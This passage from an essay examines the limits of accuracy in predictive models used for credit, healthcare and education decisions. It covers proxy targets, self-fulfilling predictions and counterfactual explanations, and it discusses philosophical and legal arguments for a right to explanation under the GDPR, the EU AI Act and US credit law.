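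A conflict ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 40% of borrowers with a certain set of answers default. Any good yes/no model will predict that they all repay, so the models can agree completely and still be wrong about 40% of these people. A low ratio shows only that retraining would probably not have changed the prediction. A high ratio is more useful, as a warning that the data aren't enough to decide the case.

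### Whether someone has to lose anyway

One could reply that any rule for deciding under uncertainty makes mistakes, and that those mistakes will inevitably affect someone. Frohnapfel and colleagues agree that multiplicity is not the developer's fault. Loan officers also disagree with one another, and few people would say that an officer wronged K merely because a colleague would have approved the loan.

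This is a good answer to anyone who demands a decision without errors, but the lender may still have reason to treat disputed cases differently. With the two 90% models, it could send those cases to a loan officer. Each model is right on exactly half of them, so the lender gains if the officer is right on more than half. If there are 180 disputed cases and the officer gets 60% of them right, the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 918. The lender would have to test whether its officers are right more than half the time on such cases.

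It also matters how many lenders use the same model. If each lender has its own, one may refuse K and another may approve, but if they all use the same model, K gets the same arbitrary refusal everywhere.

A case-level explanation doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Suppose that exactly half the applicants like K, with a steady income, missed payments and a recent move, would repay. The toy lender's rule then has the same accuracy as the simpler rule "approve anyone with a steady income", because the two rules differ only on these applicants and each is right about half of them. A faithful explanation would cite the missed payments and the move for the lender's refusal, and the steady income for the other rule's approval. Both explanations would be true of their models, but neither would give a reason for using its model. The explanation of the refusal might even lead K to think that any sensible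 lender would have refused.

If K found out about the other rule, K might try to use it to contest the decision. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, thinks that pointing to a rival system achieves little by itself, because the person would also have to show that the first system handled the case wrongly. That seems right, but if the two rules are equally accurate, the lender can't defend its rule by its accuracy either. It needs another reason, and it may have one. If a default costs more than a repaid loan earns, wrongly refusing people like K loses less money than wrongly lending to them. The lender could also prefer whichever rule is easier to read.

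To justify relying on the model for individuals, a lender would need to retrain it on varied data, record how much the resulting models disagree about each applicant, and check how often decisions turn out right at each level of disagreement. Even then, the figures would describe people who resemble K in some respect. K repays or defaults only once, so nobody can measure a rate of accuracy for K alone.

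### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can predict accurately for everyone and still be predicting the wrong quantity. Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used one that affected millions of patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy label, or stand-in, for how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients.

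Among patients whose scores put them into the programme automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses on average, according to Healthcare Dive. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly, and her care will cost $9,000 next year. The other lives far from a clinic, and her care will cost $5,000. If a model predicts both costs exactly and the hospital offers help to anyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, the second patient gets none. Counting errors separately for each group was enough to address Crawford's worry about Hinton's AI surgeon, but it wouldn't help here because both predictions are correct. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm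 predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

A faithful explanation might not help much either. It could show the second patient's doctor that the score was low because of low past spending, and the doctor might take that as a sign of good health. The doctor needs to know that the score predicts cost, which the owner could simply disclose.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But *Common healthcare algorithm biased*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients nationally and confirmed the bias.

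Obermeyer and colleagues suggested predicting a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions, instead of cost. This is clearly better, though it may have a milder form of the same fault, because a condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it. The most convincing evidence would come from examining a random sample of patients from each group, including those who had not sought care, and checking whether people with the same score are equally ill.

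### Risk and benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness wouldn't show who would gain from the extra help. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a "key assumption" of such programmes is that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. If they don't, choosing patients by an accurate score can give the help to people who would gain less from it than others.

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of rain is all anyone needs, because everyone knows what an umbrella does. A college that predicts which students will drop out is in a different position, because it may not know what an hour of advice does for them. Let $Y(0)$ be 1 if a student would drop out without advice, and $Y(1)$ be 1 if the student would drop out with it. The college could advise students whose risk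 is above some threshold $t$, or those whose expected benefit is:

$$\text{risk: } \; \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] > t \qquad\qquad \text{benefit: } \; \mathbb{E}[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X] > t$$

Here $X$ stands for what the college knows about the student. Suppose it can advise only 100 students:

| Group of 100 students | Drop out without advice | Drop out with advice | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
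| High risk | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Medium risk | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A model that predicts the first column perfectly would direct the advice to the high-risk group, where it does a quarter as much good. The college might still choose that group because it wants to help the students most at risk, and Raji and colleagues regard this as a legitimate value. They object to organisations making that choice unknowingly by adopting a tool that happens to predict risk. The table also suggests that high-risk students may need a different kind of help.

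Benefit is harder to estimate than risk. Each student either gets the advice or doesn't, so the college never sees both outcomes for the same person. It has to compare students who were advised with similar students who weren't.

The record of such systems is mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advising together with the predictions, so much of the gain may have come from the advice. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system found weak effects or none. In another randomised study, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

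Wang, Kapoor and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). After reviewing 387 reports, articles and other items, they argue that using machine learning to predict people's futures, and then making decisions about them on that basis, fails by its own standards. They would treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. *AI cannot predict the future*, a post on AI as Normal Technology, turns their seven criticisms into 27 questions that developers and campaigners can ask.

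It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the developer when nobody has measured whether a system improves anything. But Liu and colleagues point out that without a model, an organisation would fall back on something like a judge's discretion or a list of priority categories. Those procedures may have no better evidence behind them, so placing the burden only on models could keep a procedure in place that is just as bad.

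### Predictions that make themselves come true

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to test it. Suppose the lender charges K a higher interest rate because K's score is poor. If the higher payments push K into default, the score will look correct.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyse a medical version. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the people it was helping.

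With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours but raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for fast ones:

| | Before the model (all treated) | After (only slow tumours treated) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours: alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast tumours: alive at six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

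Twenty more people die, but the model's AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Conversely, a useful model can score worse because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 20 heart attacks but lowers the model's AUC from 0.70 to 0.60, and the hospital might withdraw the model for poor performance.

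Checking calibration, meaning whether predicted rates match observed ones, would at least detect that something had changed. The radiotherapy model predicted 50% survival for fast tumours, but only 30% of those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, however, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes. Useful models should therefore fail the check too. The usual remedy, updating the model on new data, would make things worse in this example. The new model would predict 30% survival for fast tumours, which would make withholding treatment from those patients look even more sensible.

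The proofs cover a simple case with one yes/no feature and a past in which doctors treated either everybody or nobody. Most hospitals are more complicated. But in simulations of the same simple case, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects.

An explanation could help here, but only if the doctor has the right knowledge. The explanation "low predicted survival because the tumour is growing fast" is faithful to the model and true of the patients. A doctor who knows that such tumours respond well to radiotherapy could see from it that the policy is backwards, much as the researchers in the pneumonia study saw that the asthma rule was dangerous.

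### The procedure around the model

Defenders of accuracy usually say that outcomes are what count. Buijsman accepts this for the sake of argument but replies that a model's accuracy is weak evidence about outcomes, because the model is only one part of a procedure that also includes people and rules. He cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with a model's help. Recruiters given an 85% accurate model did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

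Another of his examples is less convincing. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a model that was 86% accurate. But he also reports that they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, which means they switched in the other 28%. If they had switched at random, and their errors were unrelated to the model's, they would have been right about 64% of the time. To end up at 53.9%, they would have had to switch mainly when the advice was wrong.

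Buijsman concludes that people who care about outcomes have a reason to want explanations. But he acknowledges that current explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions, so his evidence seems to support testing the whole procedure more directly than it supports explaining the model. He also concedes that if an opaque model still leads to better results in practice, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain.

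One of his own examples illustrates such a test. Breast screening normally uses two radiologists. Researchers replaced one with a model that worked independently, and sent a patient for further tests if either the model or the remaining radiologist flagged her. This saved a good deal of work and detected more cancers. Because the researchers had tested the arrangement itself, they did not have to infer its effects from the model's accuracy.

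Raji and colleagues want this kind of evaluation to be standard. Ideally, an organisation would randomly choose which cases or which decision-makers get the score, then record the score, the decision and the outcome together. If the score doesn't change decisions, the problem is how people receive or use it. If decisions change but outcomes don't, the organisation needs a better intervention, and a more accurate model probably won't help.

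Comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced is easier but gives weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted a risk assessment, but warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. New York City publishes extensive information about how its risk tool performs, but according to Raji and colleagues it doesn't publish how release decisions change with the score. Outsiders can therefore check the tool's predictions but not whether judges act on them.

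## What explanation is owed to people, morally and in law

A lender could run the careful trials that Raji and colleagues recommend, find that its model leaves borrowers better off on the whole, and still have told K nothing about why it refused K a loan.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote separate three purposes an explanation might serve: justification, recourse and contestability. Justification concerns whether the lender should use this model at all, including how reliable the model is, what it predicts and whether it treats people fairly. The lender and its developers have to show these things, because ordinary applicants can't audit a model. Recourse and contestability concern one decision about one person. Recourse is K's ability to get a different answer next time by changing something, and contestability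 is the ability to give grounds for revoking the refusal K already has.

Someone who asks for recourse assumes that the refusal was sound and that the lender wants to help, whereas someone who contests a refusal thinks the lender made a mistake, which the lender may not want anyone to find. Huang and Grote therefore ask K only for enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, not for proof of the mistake.

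### Advice for next time

Counterfactual explanations are the usual way to provide recourse, and K's two are "no missed payments" and "long residence". Such advice is useful only if K can act on it. Nobody can act on "if you were three years younger", though it would be true of some models.

Even sensible advice can go wrong if following it changes something else. K might turn down a job in another town to build up a long residence, and end up without a steady income. Huang and Grote cite work by Karimi and colleagues, who propose using a model of causes and effects to recommend the least burdensome actions instead of the smallest change to the form.

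Recourse is also slightly awkward. A lender that tells people how to qualify is steering their financial choices, and if the refusal was wrong, the lender is leaving K to make up for its mistake.

### Which faults a counterfactual reveals

Suppose a clerk has put somebody else's missed payments in K's file. If the lender writes, "With no missed payments, we would have approved you," K will spot the mistake. But the lender could just as truthfully write, "With a longer residence, we would have approved you," and K would learn nothing about the missed payments. The lender could catch the mistake more easily and reliably by showing K the file and asking whether it is correct.

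A faulty formula can be harder to spot. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. Suppose she owes £14,000 and earns £40,000, a ratio of 35%, and the bank's limit is 40%. The bank's program mistakenly divides by her take-home pay of £30,000 and gets 47%. If the bank tells her that a ratio of 40% would have been low enough, she can do the division herself and object. If it tells her that another £5,000 of take-home pay would have been enough, the advice contains the same mistake as the refusal, and she will probably conclude that she earns too little.

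A counterfactual can't reveal that a model was trained to predict a badly chosen target, such as the cost of care instead of illness. If the lender had trained its model to predict which customers will be profitable instead of which will repay, K's counterfactuals would be true of the model but wouldn't show that it was predicting profit.

Counterfactuals are most useful when a rule relies on something it shouldn't. Taylor (2024) notes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that during the COVID-19 pandemic, an automated calculation replaced final exams for many UK school students and gave lower grades to students from underperforming schools. Any student told "at a different school, you would have got a higher grade" could see what was wrong with the calculation.

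Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, took a personality test for each, and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. The counterfactual explanation "with a better test score, you would have got an interview" would have supported the complaint, but Behm would also have had to show that his illness lowered the score and didn't matter for the job.

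A program designed for recourse would be unlikely to produce this kind of evidence, because it looks for things people can change, and the features an employer or a lender must not use are mostly things people can't change, such as race, sex and age. The lender could also choose which counterfactual to send, and it has no reason to choose one that reflects badly on it.

Testing each forbidden feature separately is also not enough. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still have rejected a woman of colour if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have interviewed a white man with the same record. Testing every combination of changes requires 7 tests for three yes/no features and 1,023 for ten.

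Sometimes a model is sound in general but wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of people, this counterfactual gives him good reason to think he is among the other 5%, provided he knows enough about iron, anaemia and thalassemia to see why it matters.

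### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote propose that applicants choose the questions. K would enter a limited number of altered applications and see the model's output for each. A case worker who knows the model, the law and earlier disputes would help K choose them.

K's best first query might be an application with K's correct details. If the clerk's mistake caused the refusal, the model will now approve it, and K will have strong evidence. The same query wouldn't expose Aisha's problem if the program applied the faulty formula again, and it wouldn't show that the lender was predicting the wrong thing.

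The number of queries has to be limited because every answer reveals something about the model. K already knows how the toy lender treats one kind of applicant, so seven more queries would reveal the whole rule. With a real model, people might use the answers to copy it or to work out private information about others. But with a limit, K can run out of queries without finding anything. Huang and Grote compare K to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own life but not which part of it is causing the pain. A good doctor would know what to ask, and a case worker might too.

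This would cost money, and people who are already well off may be better at using what they learn to game the model. A regulator with access to the model could find some faults more cheaply by running all 1,023 combinations on thousands of files, with no need to limit the queries. Letting K ask seems most valuable when the problem depends on something only K knows, as it did for Behm and Yaojun.

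### Informed self-advocacy

None of this shows that the lender has a duty to explain anything, but the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that it does. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court. He therefore can't obey the rules, appeal against the verdict or have any say in what the rules should be. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy.

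She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify one, she has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, that other measures wouldn't protect it as well, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. She thinks informed self-advocacy is an important enough interest wherever people can't reasonably avoid an institution with power over them, such as a court, a welfare office or the credit system. A person who can't find out such an institution's rules has no protection against its mistakes or its arbitrary use of power.

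Vredenburgh defends a right to two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can argue with it or show that somebody has misapplied it. A causal explanation states the rule and what generally causes the outcome it rewards. The lender might tell K that it refuses people with missed payments and a recent move because they often default, and that people who clear their arrears become more likely to repay. Both explanations describe how the lender treats everyone, so the right mostly calls for system-level explanation, even though it belongs to individuals.

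Her best example is an Australian program, widely known as Robodebt, that looked for people who had received too much welfare. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first six months and then lost their job. The program would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no work, and would demand money back. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct their notices without an explanation of their own case.

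Evidence of unfairness is not always enough to challenge a decision. Behm managed with a test result and no explanation, but his father was a lawyer, and Vredenburgh points out that most people don't have that advantage. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful. She can challenge the reasoning only if somebody tells her what it was.

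To keep the cost down, Vredenburgh would let institutions use a complex model and explain it with simpler rules that are roughly true of it. This seems to be the weakest part of her argument, because the people with most reason to complain may often be those the simple rules get wrong. The toy lender's simple surrogate, "approve anyone with a steady income", was wrong only about K. Vredenburgh anticipates some of this problem and proposes free experts to help people use their explanations. When the stakes are high and an institution hands out harms or entitlements, she would also forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. She treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses US law, so her argument may come close to Rudin's demand for readable models, at least for lenders.

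### Explanations for the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person they decided about. Power over other people threatens their freedom and equality even when it is used well. It is therefore acceptable only if those who govern follow proper procedures and the community has authorised them to govern. The community can't enforce limits on power unless it can check whether they are followed, and it can't meaningfully authorise something it knows nothing about. Those who govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions.

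Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter. Neither you nor anyone nearby can tell that the computer chose this person, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

The explanation he wants is one that lets a reasonably competent citizen judge a whole decision system. It should cover:

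- which rules the system applies, and whether it treats like cases alike
- what evidence it uses, including the data that developers trained it on
- whether a small change in the data, or a different but equally good model, would have reversed the result
- who made each choice, and who gave them the authority to make it

Much of this is in contracts, policies and test reports, so Lazar doesn't think anyone needs a detailed account of the model's inner workings. He also uses the Australian program as an example. Vredenburgh argues that publishing the method helped people correct their own debts, while Lazar argues that it showed the public that their government was applying a rule it had no right to apply. He thinks the government's use of that rule would have been a public concern even if nobody had received a wrong notice.

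He also uses this argument to answer people who think accuracy is enough. A wise and kind dictator might make excellent decisions, but the citizens would still have good reason to overthrow him. Medicine seems different because doctors can test a treatment, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. But a court that detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

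Lazar goes too far when he says that randomised trials are inconceivable in settings such as the courts. A court system could randomly choose which judges see a risk score, as in the trials that Raji and colleagues recommend, even though it could never check the prediction for a particular detained defendant. But such a trial would measure results, and his main point is that good results don't give anyone the right to govern.

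It is less clear how much of this applies to K. One small lender hardly governs anybody. A company whose credit score most lenders use comes closer to governing people, since its choices affect who can borrow across a country.

### Objections and replies

Taylor accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that institutions can supply them. It may be impossible to find out what made a difference to the output of a very complex model, and even knowing that may not be enough for the person affected. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Loan history might count because it shows how responsibly people use credit, or only because it goes along with being rich, which is a much less fair reason. To tell which, the applicant needs to know the reasons for the rule, but a program has no reasons of its own. Taylor adds that explaining everything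 would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. She suggests judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

The first point is too pessimistic about simple counterfactuals, because anyone who can run the model can check them. On the second, the lender's staff can have reasons even if the program doesn't, and Vredenburgh wants them to state those reasons. Taylor replies that companies usually keep such reasons secret. That is true, but it seems more like an argument for a duty to disclose them than against one.

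Taylor's alternative, a focus on outcomes, works well for patterns. Anyone who counts grades by school can see that students at weaker schools lost out. The approach does less for K, because one refusal isn't a pattern. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well it would serve goals such as individual autonomy.

Another objection is that K wouldn't understand the explanation. Grote and Norbert Paulo argued in 2025 that interpreting explanations of algorithms correctly takes statistical skill and knowledge of the subject, which most people don't have. They would prefer independent institutions to establish that models are safe, as happens with medicines. In a later paper, Grote and Huang reply that counterfactuals are easier to understand than statistics, and that case workers can supply the missing expertise. They also object that leaving everything to institutions takes away the individual's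 agency. Yaojun's case suggests that both papers are partly right, because he can easily understand the sentence about his diet but might need a doctor to tell him why it is wrong.

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) makes the most sweeping objection, arguing that in most cases a right to an explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people want from it. It also finds no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) had suggested that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be.

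Lazar replies that officials can state which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who authorised them, without anyone needing to look inside their heads. Institutions that use algorithms can do the same. The right Vredenburgh defends also applies to human bureaucracies, and she points out that the law already requires many of them to give reasons. On both views, the complaint about a double standard supports demanding explanations from people too.

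The objection that the right is superfluous is harder to answer. If K can inspect the file, appeal to a person and rely on a regulator to test the model, an explanation may add little. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to see how anyone could know how rare they are, since by definition nobody finds them without an explanation.

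### The European dispute and the 2025 judgment

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automated decisions mainly in two articles. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, it usually gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person the right to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

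Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR entitled anyone to an explanation of a specific decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it didn't. Only the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding, mentions such an explanation, and they read Article 15 as covering only how the system works in general. Selbst and Powles replied that the "meaningful information" Article 15 requires is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

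A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10 phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by withholding meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. Another court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company must provide. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about him or her was made. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the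 result.

This is much closer to Selbst and Powles's position, though it also supports part of the opposing view, since principles and procedures belong to the system as well as to the case. The words "actually applied" may be the hardest to satisfy. A reason that only sounds sensible or an attribution that doesn't describe the model faithfully wouldn't meet this standard. A lender that uses an opaque network may find it hard to show that its explanation does.

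The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that wants to withhold information on this ground must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A national law can't automatically rule out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

K could therefore ask a European lender for both of K's counterfactuals, but the Court does not say in its summary how many a lender must give or who chooses them. If a loan officer really made the decision, K might not have this right, because Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means. The Court had limited that exception in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

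### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act covers decisions that people make with a model's help. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk systems, includes those that assess people's creditworthiness.

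The word "role" in Article 86 could help K. If a manager applies a cut-off to the model's estimate of K's risk, the article should cover the cut-off as well as the estimate. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment it probably adds most in cases where a person made the final decision.

It is hard to say when K could start using it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of its provisions, including Article 86. A few days before that date, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the requirements for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, but the general starting date hasn't changed. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so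 on its wording it seems to have applied since August.

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. K could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit. Until a court decides, K would be unwise to count on this right before December 2027.

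### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Vredenburgh contrasts this with US employment law, under which an employer must justify its hiring practices once there is statistical evidence of discrimination.

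The lender must give the "principal reasons", and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But the official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

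The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. In a model with many factors, these two methods can produce different lists, just as K's Shapley values changed with the reference group.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if that wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the circulars' current status is worth checking before citing them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation,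 so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

K's notice from an American lender might therefore list "payment history" and "length of residence". With these reasons, K could check the file for a clerk's mistake, but wouldn't learn that either change alone would have led to an approval, which K would most need to know before applying again.
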